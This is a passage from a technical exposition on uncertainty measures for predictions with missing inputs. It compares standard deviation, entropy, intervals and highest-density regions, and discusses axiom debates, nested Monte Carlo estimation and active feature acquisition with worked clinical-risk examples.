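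For individual cases, the rule holds if the outcome is a linear function of normally distributed inputs plus constant noise, but not in general. In one of their counterexamples, a single input x has mean 0 and variance 1.5. The outcome has mean 2x and variance x², so it is noisier when x is far from zero. When x is missing, the variance of the outcome is 7.5. Measuring x reduces it to 1.5 on average, but if x is 3, the variance rises to 9. The variance rises above 7.5 whenever x is more than 2.74 from zero, which is about 2.5% of cases.

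The rule can also fail on average when doctors choose whom to test. If they skip a blood test only for patients who are obviously well, the untested patients may all have a risk near 1%, while the tested patients have a wide range of higher risks. The untested patients' outcomes are then easier to predict, even though their records contain less information.

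## What a standard deviation hides, and the rival measures

Distributions of predictions with very different shapes can have the same mean and standard deviation. A reader who sees only those two numbers cannot tell which shape the distribution has, even if the standard deviation is perfectly calibrated.

### Three patients with the same mean and spread

Suppose three patients each have a mean predicted risk of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The first patient's predictions follow a normal distribution. The second is missing one yes-or-no test and has a risk of either 7% or 13%, with equal probability. The third has a risk of 16% with probability 0.2 and 8.5% with probability 0.8, which gives a mean of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 10 and a variance of 0.2 × 6² + 0.8 × 1.5² = 9.

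The probability that the risk is 16% or more is 2.3% for the normal distribution, zero for the patient whose risk is either 7% or 13%, and 20% for the patient whose risk is either 8.5% or 16%. A doctor who assumed a normal distribution for all three would underestimate this probability almost ninefold for the last patient.

A third number, *skewness*, still does not distinguish all three patients. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 1.5 for the patient with 8.5% or 16%, but zero for the other two because their distributions are symmetric.

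The normal assumption also fails in the A and B example. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 20% chance that the risk is 8% or more, but the true chance is 10%.

### How large the tail can be

The *one-sided Chebyshev inequality* limits the probability of a high value when only the mean m and the standard deviation s are available. For any distribution and any positive k,

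P(X ≥ m + ks) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

To prove the bound, let u be any positive number. Whenever X is at least ks above its mean m, (X − m + us)² is at least (k + u)²s². The average of (X − m + us)² over the whole distribution is (1 + u²)s², so the probability that X is that high is at most (1 + u²)/(k + u)². This limit is lowest when u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

A risk of 16% is two standard deviations above the mean of 10%, so its probability is at most 1/5. The patient with 8.5% or 16% is the worst case, because a distribution reaches this limit only when all its probability is at m − s/k and m + ks, which here are 8.5% and 16%. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) constructs such distributions to show that limits like this one cannot be improved without further assumptions. Statisticians usually name the inequality after Francesco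 Cantelli, who published it in the 1920s, but *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) traces it to an 1874 work by Chebyshev.

The better-known two-sided inequality limits the probability of being at least k standard deviations from the mean in either direction to 1/k². At one standard deviation this limit is 100%, which rules nothing out, while the one-sided limit is 50%. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) gives exact limits for intervals that are not centered on the mean. For example, the probability of being at least one standard deviation above the mean or at least two below it is at most 5/9.

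If the distribution is known to have a single peak, the limit at two standard deviations falls from 20% to 8.9%. But yes-or-no inputs often produce several peaks. In the A and B example, given only the mean and standard deviation, the probability that the risk is 8% or more could be anywhere from zero to 59%.

### Rare values far from the rest

A standard deviation gives great weight to distant values because it squares their distance from the mean. Bialynicki-Birula and Rudnicki (2010), in *Entropic Uncertainty Relations in Quantum Physics*, illustrate this with a particle that is almost certainly in one region but has a tiny chance of being far away. The main region has a length of about L, and the distant one, which has probability 1/N, is N times L away. The variance of the particle's position is

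L² × (N − 1/N + 1/12).

As N grows, the probability of the distant region vanishes, but the standard deviation grows roughly as L√N, without limit.

The same can happen with a predicted cost. Suppose that a completion gives an annual cost within a $1,000 range with probability 99%, and a cost about $100,000 higher with probability 1%. The standard deviation is about $10,000, but would be $289 without the distant costs. If the distant costs are instead $10 million higher and have probability 0.01%, the standard deviation is about $100,000.

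Bialynicki-Birula and Rudnicki consider this growth a flaw, since common sense suggests that the uncertainty should stay finite. An insurer might disagree, because a claim of $10 million could bankrupt a small company, however rare it is, although the distant costs add about $1,000 to the expected cost in both cases. The standard deviation misleads here mainly if the reader takes it for the size of a typical deviation.

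Predicted probabilities cannot be so extreme, because they lie between 0 and 1. If the mean prediction is m, the variance is at most m(1 − m). But if 99% of completions give a predicted risk of zero and the other 1% give a risk of 100%, the standard deviation is still about 10 percentage points.

In their other example, a patient's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12%, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A test then shows that the risk is either between 0 and 3% or between 9% and 12%. This rules out the middle half of the range, but the standard deviation rises to 4.6 points because the remaining values are those furthest from the mean.

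### Small risks and large risks

The same standard deviation can also mean different things at different levels of risk. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the standard deviation is 0.45 percentage points. If it is equally likely to be 45% or 55%, the standard deviation is 5 points, about eleven times as large. But the higher risk is ten times the lower one in the first case, and only about a fifth more in the second.

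Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Among 1,000 such patients, a risk of 1% instead of 0.1% raises the expected number of events by 9, while a risk of 55% instead of 45% raises it by 100. The standard deviation is therefore suitable for planning hospital beds. A doctor looking for patients at unusually high risk of a rare disease may care more about the tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1%. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.82 for the small risks and 0.10 for the large ones, so the small risks now rank as more uncertain.

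Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call the effect *boundary suppression*. Because the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), it must be small for a rare class, however strongly the predictions disagree in relative terms. They propose dividing the variance by twice the mean:

C = s²/(2m).

C is about 0.0018 for the small risks and 0.0025 for the large ones. The variance for the large risks is 123 times that for the small ones, while C is only 1.4 times as large.

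They tested C on 39,970 photographs of the retina, which a neural network graded for diabetic eye disease. The network made 30 predictions for each test image, each with different plausible parameters. The uncertainty therefore came from the model and not from missing inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. They ranked the images by uncertainty, imagined sending the most uncertain ones to a specialist, and counted the serious cases among the rest that the network had wrongly classified as safe. Over all possible numbers of referrals, ranking by C for the serious grades gave an error 56% lower than ranking by variance.

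Dividing by the mean can give a badly wrong value when the distribution is strongly skewed. C approximates one class's share of an information measure, and the approximation assumes that the predictions are close to their mean. Suppose 1% of completions give a risk of 50% and the others give zero. C is then 0.25, more than ten times the correct value of 0.023. Toure and Stephens provide a check based on skewness that flags such cases, but these cases may be common for rare diseases.

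### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how hard it is to guess which value will occur. For values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in units called bits. A certain value has an entropy of zero, two equally likely values have 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. For a continuous quantity such as a risk, the analyst first divides the scale into bins and uses the probability of each bin.

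Entropy avoids both problems that Bialynicki-Birula and Rudnicki describe. A region's contribution to the entropy goes to zero as its probability does, however distant the region is. With bins 3 percentage points wide, a risk equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12% has an entropy of 2 bits. When the test rules out the middle half of that range, the entropy falls to 1 bit, as one would expect after gaining information.

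The result depends on the width of the bins, and for a smooth distribution, halving the width adds about 1 bit. *Differential entropy* avoids bins by replacing the sum with an integral over the probability density, but *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) points out that it can fall to minus infinity and that it changes with the scale of measurement. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points has a differential entropy of 3.6 bits. If the modeller writes the same risks as fractions, so that 10% becomes 0.10, the entropy is −3.0 bits.

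A more basic objection is that entropy ignores how far apart the possible values are. A risk equally likely to be 7% or 13% has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, or 0% or 100%. In *Uncertainty relations revisited*, a paper for physics teachers, Englert (2023) concludes that entropy and the standard deviation serve different purposes. But he also criticizes the standard deviation. He says physicists adopted it in the late 1920s out of habit, without arguing for it, and doubts that Werner Heisenberg would have chosen it for a particle with two well-separated possible positions.

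Much of the literature on classifiers uses the entropy of the outcome instead of the entropy of the predictions. The outcome's entropy depends only on the mean prediction, so it is 0.469 bits for all three patients with a mean risk of 10%. The average amount by which learning the missing inputs would reduce this entropy is called *mutual information*, and it corresponds to the variance of the predictions in the law of total variance. Mutual information is 0.0073 bits for the patient with 7% or 13% and 0.0065 bits for the patient with 8.5% or 16%. It therefore does not reveal the high risk either, and is slightly lower for the patient who has a one-in-five chance of a 16% risk.

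### Intervals and highest-density regions

The middle 95% interval is a *quantile interval*, which cuts off equal probability at each end. It shows the tenfold difference between the risks of 0.1% and 1%, which the standard deviation does not show.

A *highest-density region* is the smallest set of values that contains a stated share of the probability. To find it, the analyst adds values in descending order of probability density until the set contains that share. The region can consist of separate pieces. After the test that rules out risks between 3% and 9%, the middle 95% interval still runs from just above 0 to just below 12%. The 95% highest-density region leaves out the gap and is half as long as it was before the test.

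The measures give quite different descriptions of the three patients.

| Measure | Normal | 7% or 13% | 8.5% or 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Entropy, one-point bins | 3.6 bits | 1 bit | 0.7 bits |
| Middle 50% interval | 8.0–12.0% | 7–13% | 8.5% only |
| Middle 95% interval | 4.1–15.9% | 7–13% | 8.5–16% |
| Smallest set with 80% of the probability | 6.2–13.8% | 7% and 13% | 8.5% only |

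The patient whose risk is either 8.5% or 16% has the lowest entropy but the highest chance of a 16% risk. Two of the other measures leave out the 16% risk, because a set that needs to contain only 50% or 80% of the probability can exclude a value with a probability of 20%. Anyone who reports an interval therefore has to choose a level high enough to include the rarest value of interest.

The choice of level also matters for distant values. Englert describes another family of measures, each defined as the lowest average penalty for replacing the whole distribution with a single value. If the penalty is the squared distance, the result is the variance. If it is the absolute distance, the best single value is the median, and the result is the average distance from it. The table shows how these measures respond to the rare high costs.

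| Measure | 1% chance of about $100,000 more | 0.01% chance of about $10 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Average distance from the median | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Width of the middle 95% interval | $950 | $950 |
| Length of the 95% highest-density region | $950 | $950 |

The 95% interval stays narrow because the distant costs have a probability below 2.5%. If that probability were 3%, the interval would stretch across the whole gap. The average distance from the median changes gradually with that probability and still reflects the distant costs. This measure has seldom been the standard choice, perhaps because it is harder to use in formulas.

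Englert also considers the case where the single value must be one that can actually occur. The variance then increases by the squared distance from the mean to the nearest possible value. In the A and B example, the possible risk nearest the mean of 4.8% is 7%, and using it gives a typical error of √(14.76 + 2.2²), or 4.4 points, instead of 3.8.

### The dispute over axioms

Because the measures disagree, several researchers have tried to choose between them by listing properties that any good measure of uncertainty should have. Wimmer and colleagues proposed an influential list for classifiers in 2023. The list applies to distributions of predicted probabilities, whatever makes the predictions vary.

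*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares variance and mutual information on an extended version of this list. The table gives the paper's results for four of the properties. The last column follows from the definition of a highest-density region and the examples above.

| Property | Variance | Mutual information | Length of highest-density region |
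|---|---|---|---|
| Zero only if all predictions are the same | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rises when predictions move outwards around the same mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stays the same when every prediction shifts by the same amount | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely | No | No | Yes |

Variance and mutual information differ only on the shift property. If the risks of 7% and 13% become 47% and 53%, the standard deviation is still 3 points, but mutual information falls from 0.0073 to 0.0026 bits. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Sale and colleagues argue that a measure of missing knowledge should not change here, because the person making the prediction knows just as much as before.

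Toure and Stephens draw the opposite conclusion. Their measure C also fails the shift property, and they prove that this failure is what prevents boundary suppression. A measure that gives the same result for 7% and 13% as for 47% and 53% cannot also reflect that 13% is nearly twice 7%. Toure and Stephens accept the failure because rare classes are often the ones that matter most.

The choice between variance and mutual information often makes little difference in practice. Sale and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether each measure was higher for pictures of handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. Variance was higher for a digit than for a piece of clothing 88.2% of the time, and mutual information 89.5%. In a similar test with photographs of objects and house numbers, the figures were 76.1% and 76.0%. These comparisons cover whole datasets,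 so they are little guide to rare classes, where Toure and Stephens found a large difference.

Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, reject the usual definition of spread. An earlier set of axioms for continuous outcomes ordered distributions by their variance, so variance was almost bound to satisfy them. Goring and colleagues instead call a distribution more uncertain if it is flatter, meaning that probability has moved from high-density values to low-density ones. Moving probability into the gap between 3% and 9% makes the distribution flatter but lowers its variance. Variance therefore violates their revised axioms, which the length of the highest-density region satisfies.

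To avoid choosing a single level, they also average this length over all levels from 0 to 100%. The average length and the variance can rank even simple distributions in opposite orders. Two of their examples are a U-shaped distribution between 0 and 1, with most of the probability near the ends, and a hump centred on 1/2. The U-shape has the larger standard deviation (0.35 against 0.22) but the smaller average length (0.363 against 0.375).

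Their definition could similarly be criticized as circular. It considers only how densely the probability is packed, so a measure of packed length unsurprisingly satisfies it. Moving two separate groups of predictions further apart doesn't change the uncertainty under this definition. Goring and colleagues defend the definition by proving that it is equivalent to comparing how far distributions are from uniform, under a broad class of distance measures. But these distance measures also ignore how far apart the predicted values are, which is often what a patient wants to know.

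A more practical problem is that the measure requires a smooth density, while random completions can give a finite list of possible values, which has a total length of zero. The measure therefore assigns no uncertainty to the patient whose possible values are 7% and 13%, or to the patient in the A and B example. Englert's minimum requirements for a measure of uncertainty rule this out, since they allow the lowest value only when a single outcome is possible.

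Goring and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated data, where the task was to predict the most likely value and identify the least reliable predictions. The averaged length did better than variance and differential entropy when the researchers calculated the measures from the true distribution. When they used an estimate instead, as a user would have to, the averaged length did worse than the others on data with one peak and only slightly better on data with two peaks.

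In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that the axioms follow from the choice of a *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction, and are not universal truths. The choice of loss therefore determines the measure. Squared error leads to the variance of the predictions, and *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, leads to mutual information.

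They prove that the shift property holds only for squared error and its close relatives. For two equally likely predictions, a − h and a + h, with h small, the measure is approximately h² times half the curvature at a of a function determined by the loss. If shifting both predictions never changes the measure, the curvature must be the same everywhere, so the function must be quadratic. For log loss, the curvature is 1/[a(1 − a)], which is 4 at a risk of 50% and about 101 at a risk of 1%, so the same small difference in risk increases the measure far more near zero than near 50%.

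This also shows how far the two measures can disagree. If all the predictions lie between 10% and 90%, mutual information in natural units (bits times 0.693) is between 2 and 5.6 times the variance, so the two will usually rank patients in a similar order. If risks can be as low as 0.1%, the upper limit is about 500 times the variance, and the rankings can be completely different.

If a predictor gives an event a probability of zero and the event happens, the squared error is 1, while the log loss is infinite. Any loss with the shift property gives this mistake a finite penalty. A hospital that considers it the worst kind of error has a reason to prefer log loss, even though log loss lacks the shift property.

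Alamri and colleagues' argument is persuasive for variance and mutual information, since both are derived from a loss function. It is less persuasive as a reply to Goring and colleagues, who want a measure for predicting the most likely value. Goring and colleagues cite a proof that no loss function is minimized by the most likely value for every continuous distribution, so their measure cannot be derived from a loss in the same way.

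### The case for the standard deviation

For a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation determine every probability and every interval. Predictions are often close to normal when many missing inputs each contribute a little. For example, a patient might be untested for 20 independent conditions, each with probability 0.5 and each adding 1 percentage point to the risk if present. The probability that they add 15 points or more is 2.1%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 2.2%, with the usual half-point correction for whole numbers. There is no reason to expect this agreement when only one or two important inputs are missing, as in most of the examples above.

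Even when a distribution's shape is unknown, at least 89% of it lies within three standard deviations of its mean, as Estler (1997) points out in *A Distribution-Independent Bound on the Level of Confidence*, a note for engineers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For a normal distribution the figure is 99.7%. Estler considers the lower figure adequate for many measurements, and a laboratory that uses it doesn't have to argue about the exact shape.

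The standard deviation also suits anyone who judges predictions by squared error or the Brier score, since these lead to the variance. Another advantage is that the variance contributions of independent inputs add up, as they do for A and B, and laboratories combine sources of measurement error in the same way. Interval widths do not add up like this. Suppose two independent conditions each occur in 2% of patients and each raise the risk by 10 points. If only one condition is unknown, the middle 95% interval has zero width. If both are unknown, 4% of patients have at least one, and the interval is 10 points wide. Entropy has additive rules of its own, but highest-density regions generally do not.

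Finally, the standard deviation is easy to calculate. A computer needs only running totals of the predictions and their squares, whereas an entropy needs bins and a highest-density region needs an estimate of the density. The standard deviation also uses the draws efficiently if the distribution is normal. With 500 draws, the 97.5th percentile calculated from the mean and standard deviation has a typical error of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the percentile read directly from the sorted list. The sorted list would need about 1,200 draws to match the smaller error, which would take little time for a risk calculator but far too long for many uses of a diffusion model that needs three minutes per completion.

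## Averaging the spread over the values an input might take

The spread of 3.84 points in the A and B example does not show which test to order first. Hospitals face the same choice with many more inputs. *Prediction and Inference with Missing Data in Patient Alert Systems* (Storlie, Therneau and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at the Mayo Clinic that uses about 200 inputs to predict which patients on general wards will deteriorate. Patients in its training data were missing 25 inputs on average. Storlie and colleagues wanted to know how much obtaining one particular value would reduce the uncertainty in a patient's predicted risk.

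A *candidate input* is a missing input that someone could measure next. The spread left after measuring it can depend on the value found. Its *expected remaining spread* is the average of that spread over the values the input might take.

### The two-level calculation

Let x_j be the candidate and x_R the other missing inputs. The expected remaining spread is

R_j = E[ SD( f(x_O, x_j, x_R) | x_O, x_j ) | x_O ].

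The inner standard deviation treats x_j as known and x_R as random. The outer average then runs over the possible values of x_j, given the observed inputs. The Monte Carlo version draws K values of the candidate and L completions for each value:

```
for each candidate input j:
    for k = 1 to K:
        draw a value v of x_j, given x_O
        for l = 1 to L:
            draw the other missing inputs, given x_O and x_j = v
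            f[l] = prediction for the completed record
        s[k] = standard deviation of f[1], ..., f[L]
    R[j] = average of s[1], ..., s[K]
choose the candidate with the smallest R[j]
```

With J candidates, this takes J × K × L runs of the predictor. For 25 candidates and 100 draws at each level, that is 250,000 runs. A risk calculator can finish them quickly, but a diffusion model that needs three minutes per completion would take almost a year and a half.

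In the A and B example, measuring A leaves the 2.4 points of spread that come from B, whether or not the patient has A. Measuring B leaves 6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 3.0 points. The rule therefore picks A, although this is a mistake for a doctor who only has to decide whether to treat at 8%.

The inner draws must depend on v as well as on the observed inputs. If the prediction is the sum of two missing inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, measuring one leaves a spread of 0.6. A program that ignored v when drawing the other input would give a spread of 1, understating how much the measurement helps.

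If a candidate has only a few possible values, the computer can calculate the spread for each value and weight it by that value's probability. A yes-or-no test then requires two inner calculations instead of 100.

Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, study a general form of this rule, *stepwise uncertainty reduction*, which chooses the measurement with the smallest expected remaining uncertainty and repeats the calculation after each result. Each choice accounts only for the effect of the next measurement. Suppose a patient's risk is 10% if two tests agree and 2% if they disagree, and each test is positive half the time, independently of the other. The spread is 4 points. Learning either result alone leaves it at 4, but learning both reduces it to zero. The rule therefore assigns no benefit to either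 test and would choose any third input that lowered the spread slightly.

### The average cannot rise, but the spread can

By the law of total variance, the average variance left after measuring x_j is the current variance minus the variance of the mean prediction across the values of x_j. The subtracted variance cannot be negative, so measuring x_j cannot increase the variance on average.

The same is true of standard deviations because of *Jensen's inequality*. For a function that curves downwards, such as the square root, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. The average standard deviation is therefore at most the square root of the average variance, which is at most the present standard deviation.

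The statistician Morris DeGroot argued in 1962 that every reasonable measure of uncertainty should fall on average when information arrives, but some familiar measures do not. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of having a condition that would raise their risk by 10 points, and a related test will change that chance to either 0 or 4%, with equal probability. Before the test, the middle 95% interval for the patient's risk has zero width. Afterwards, its width is 10 points half the time and zero otherwise, so the average width rises to 5 points.

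Bect and Zhu (2026), in *Uncertainty functionals revisited*, show that a measure always passes DeGroot's test if it is the lowest expected penalty that any action can achieve. They also prove that *concavity*, the condition DeGroot used for a finite set of possible values, is not enough when there are infinitely many. Their counterexample is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the values of a quantity, where p is the probability of each value. If the quantity is continuous, each value has probability zero, so the sum is zero. If a measurement then reveals the quantity's size but not its sign, two equally likely values remain, and the sum rises to 1/2 whatever the size.

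The guarantee for the spread holds only on average. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% if she does not have condition C. If she has C, her risk is 32% with another condition, D, and 8% without it. C has probability 0.5 and D has probability 0.78, independently. The present spread is 7.8 points. Testing for C reduces the spread to zero if she does not have it, but raises it to about 10 points if she does, because her risk then depends on D. The two results are equally likely, so the average spread after the test is 5 points, but half the time the doctor will be less certain than before.

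John D. Cook's *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) gives a rule for an unknown probability with a beta distribution, the standard choice for such problems. A success always lowers the variance if the prior odds against it are at most 2 to 1, but a less likely success may raise it. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 9.0 points. A success raises the standard deviation to 11.1 points, while a failure lowers it to 8.3. A comment on *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) describes the same effect in election forecasting, where a poll can show that opinion is more volatile than the model assumed and so could move further before election day.

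When the inputs are jointly normal and the predictor is linear in them, the remaining spread is the same for every value of the candidate. One outer draw is then enough, and all the completions can be sampled for that value.

### Averaging standard deviations or variances

In the example with C and D, measuring D always leaves a spread of 6 points. If D is present, the risk is either 20% or 32%, and if D is absent, it is either 20% or 8%. The choice between the two tests depends on what the computer averages.

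| Test | Spread left | Average standard deviation | Average variance | Root of average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 50 | 7.1 |
| D | always 6 | 6 | 36 | 6.0 |

The rule picks C if it averages standard deviations and D if it averages variances. Squaring makes a spread of 10 count four times as much as a spread of 5, so averaging variances penalizes a test that sometimes leaves the doctor very uncertain.

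The average variance is the expected squared difference between the mean prediction after the test and the full-input prediction, so it is the right choice for anyone who judges predictions by squared error or the Brier score. The expected fall in variance, divided by the present variance, is the input's *first-order Sobol' index*, a measure used in *sensitivity analysis*, the study of which inputs matter most to a model. In the original example, this index is 9/14.76, or 61%, for A and 39% for B.

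The average standard deviation corresponds to a less familiar penalty. Suppose a forecaster states a mean m and a spread t, and when the full-input prediction f becomes known, pays

(f − m)²/(2t) + t/2.

The best choice of m is the mean of the predictions. If V is their variance, the expected penalty is V/(2t) + t/2, which reaches its minimum of √V when t = √V. The standard deviation is therefore also the lowest expected penalty under a rule that penalizes both a wide stated spread and errors outside it. This version suits someone who wants the stated margin to be as narrow as possible on average.

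The clinic's next step can help decide between C and D. Among 100 patients like this one, test C would settle the prediction for 50 and leave the other 50 with a spread of 10 points. C is attractive if the clinic can give those 50 the second test. If the clinic has to act on the predictions after one test, D leaves a smaller average squared error. The computer can calculate both averages from the same draws, so detecting a disagreement between them requires no extra sampling. The averages agree for A and B because the remaining spread does not depend on either test's result.

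### Too few completions per value

A standard deviation calculated from a small sample is too low on average. The variance of L samples, calculated with divisor L − 1, is right on average, but the square root is a concave function, so the average of the square roots is lower than the square root of the average. For normal data, the shortfall is about 1/(4(L − 1)) of the true standard deviation.

| Completions per value | Average shortfall of the standard deviation |
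|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.25% |

Drawing more values of the candidate does not reduce this shortfall. With L = 5 and a true remaining spread of 6, the estimate approaches 5.64 as K grows. If every candidate left normally distributed predictions, all the estimates would be too low by the same percentage and the candidates' ranking would not change.

This pattern does not hold for yes-or-no inputs. After measuring A, the only unknown is B, and 59% of the time five completions contain no case of B, which makes the estimated spread zero. Over all sets of five completions, the estimate averages 1.5 points instead of 2.4, a shortfall of 36%. After measuring B, it averages 2.9 instead of 3.0.

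The ranking happens to be right here. But if B added 11 points to the risk instead of 8, the remaining spread would be 3.3 after measuring A and still 3.0 after measuring B, so B would be the better choice. Estimates from five completions would average 2.1 for A and 2.9 for B, so the rule would pick A even with unlimited values of K. With 20 completions, the averages would be 3.02 for A and 3.00 for B, which barely puts them in the right order.

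Averaging variances avoids this bias. Two completions per value are enough, because half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance for any distribution. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out as K grows. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that the standard estimators in sensitivity analysis work in much the same way. These *pick-freeze* estimators fix one group of inputs, draw the others twice and compare the two results.

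A bias returns if the modeller calculates the fall in variance directly, as the variance of the K inner averages. Each average has sampling error, so the averages vary more than they should. Zhang and Chen give the excess as the true average remaining variance divided by L. With five completions per value, an input unrelated to everything else in the A and B example would appear to remove 14.76/5, or almost 3, units of variance. The modeller can avoid this bias by estimating the average remaining variance and subtracting it from the present variance.

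### Dividing the draws between the two levels

The two-level calculation is a case of *nested Monte Carlo*, in which each term of an outer average depends on an inner estimate. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove limits on its error. If the function applied to the inner average is smooth enough, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

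1/K + 1/L².

The 1/K part is random error from the limited number of outer draws. The 1/L² part is the square of the bias, which is of order 1/L. Increasing K alone makes the estimate converge to a wrong value. For functions with sharp corners, the guarantee weakens to 1/K + 1/L.

With T = K × L runs, the typical error in the smooth case falls fastest when K grows in proportion to L². K is then of order T^(2/3), L is of order T^(1/3), and the error falls as T^(−1/3). Boumezoued, Cherchali and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* that halving the error therefore takes eight times as many runs. An ordinary average needs four times as many.

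For example, suppose half the possible values of a continuous input leave no spread in the predictions, and the other half leave normally distributed predictions with a spread of 10. The correct average is 5. The table shows the errors for different ways of dividing 10,000 runs.

| Values drawn, K | Completions per value, L | Bias | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | −1.01 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
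| 2,000 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 25 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An equal split gives more than twice the error of the best one in the table. Splitting 80,000 runs into 4,000 values with 20 completions each would bring the total error down to 0.10. Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, points out that, in theory, it is better to use more outer draws and fewer inner ones, the opposite of earlier practical advice.

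The theoretical split applies to very large budgets. In one of Rainforth and colleagues' tests, the best K was about T^0.5 for a thousand runs and T^0.6 for ten million, still below T^(2/3). The best split also depends on the problem, so Zhang and Chen set it with a pilot run, and found that a tenth of the budget was enough for the pilot. If drawing a value of the candidate is slow, Boumezoued and colleagues' analysis supports using more completions per value, because each completion reuses the slow draw.

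The slow convergence is sometimes avoidable. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the ordinary rate returns when the outer quantity has only finitely many values and the computer treats each value as a separate problem. It also returns when the function applied to the inner average is a straight line or a whole-number power, which is why averaging variances takes much less computation than averaging standard deviations. But planning two measurements in advance can add another level of nesting, and halving the error then takes about 16 times as many runs.

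### Multilevel methods

*Multilevel Monte Carlo* reduces the cost by making most of the draws with small inner samples and correcting the bias with a few larger ones. For normal predictions, the average standard deviation from five completions is 94.0% of the true value. With 10, 20 and 40 completions it is 97.3%, 98.7% and 99.4%. The last figure is the first one plus three corrections:

99.4% = 94.0% + 3.3% + 1.4% + 0.7%.

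The computer estimates each part separately. To estimate the correction from five completions to ten, it draws ten completions for one value of the candidate and calculates their standard deviation. It then splits them into two groups of five, calculates the standard deviation of each group, and subtracts the average of those two from the standard deviation of all ten. Because both calculations use the same completions, most of the random error cancels. The corrections at the higher levels are small and vary little, so the computer needs only a few of the large samples, which take the most computation.

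*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) analyses this method for a nested average of logarithms. Under certain conditions on the data, the method reduces the computing needed to reach a typical error of ε from order ε⁻³ to order ε⁻². Making the error ten times smaller then takes about 100 times as much computing instead of 1,000. In an earlier paper, Goda removes the remaining bias by choosing the level of each correction at random and dividing the result by the probability of choosing that level.

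A simpler version uses only one correction, doubling the standard deviation of ten completions and subtracting the average of the standard deviations of their two halves. For normal data, this changes a shortfall of 2.7% into an excess of 0.5%. It works less well when the remaining spread comes from a rare condition, because the ten completions may not contain a case of it.

Multilevel methods also gain less when the outer calculation involves a threshold, such as the probability that the mean prediction will reach 8% after the next test. A tiny change in the inner average can then switch the result from 0 to 1. Boumezoued and colleagues explain that the corrections can then vary about as much as the basic estimate, though they prove that splitting the inner sample into halves still helps.

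Rainforth and colleagues simulated cancer treatment decisions in which doctors treat a patient if the estimated chance of success is above 35%. The bias fluctuated as the number of inner simulations grew, because each simulated treatment either succeeds or fails, so the estimate can take only a few values. For example, a patient with a true chance of 30% should not receive the treatment. With two simulations, the estimate passes the threshold if at least one succeeds, which happens 51% of the time. With three, at least two must succeed, which happens 22% of the time.

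## Choosing the next input by spread or by information

*Active feature acquisition* is the task of measuring inputs one at a time for each case. After every result, the system either chooses another input or stops and makes a prediction. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe the usual goal as minimizing the average of

prediction loss + α × cost of the measurements,

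where a larger α makes the system more reluctant to pay for another measurement. Some systems have a fixed budget for each case instead. Different patients can get different tests, whereas ordinary feature selection picks one set of inputs for everyone.

A simple system scores each candidate input and measures the one with the best score. The expected remaining spread is one possible score, but much of the literature uses *information gain*.

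### Information gain

The information gain of a candidate input x_j is the expected fall in the entropy of the outcome Y from measuring it:

I_j = H(Y | x_O) − E[ H(Y | x_O, x_j) | x_O ].

In the A and B example, the patient's mean risk is 4.8%, so the entropy of her outcome is 0.278 bits. Testing for A changes the mean prediction to 1.8% or 7.8%, with equal probability, and lowers the average entropy to 0.263 bits. Testing for B changes the mean prediction to 12% with probability 0.1 and to 4% otherwise, and lowers the average entropy to 0.271 bits. The information gain is 0.015 bits for A and 0.007 bits for B, so A is the better test by this measure, as it is by expected remaining spread.

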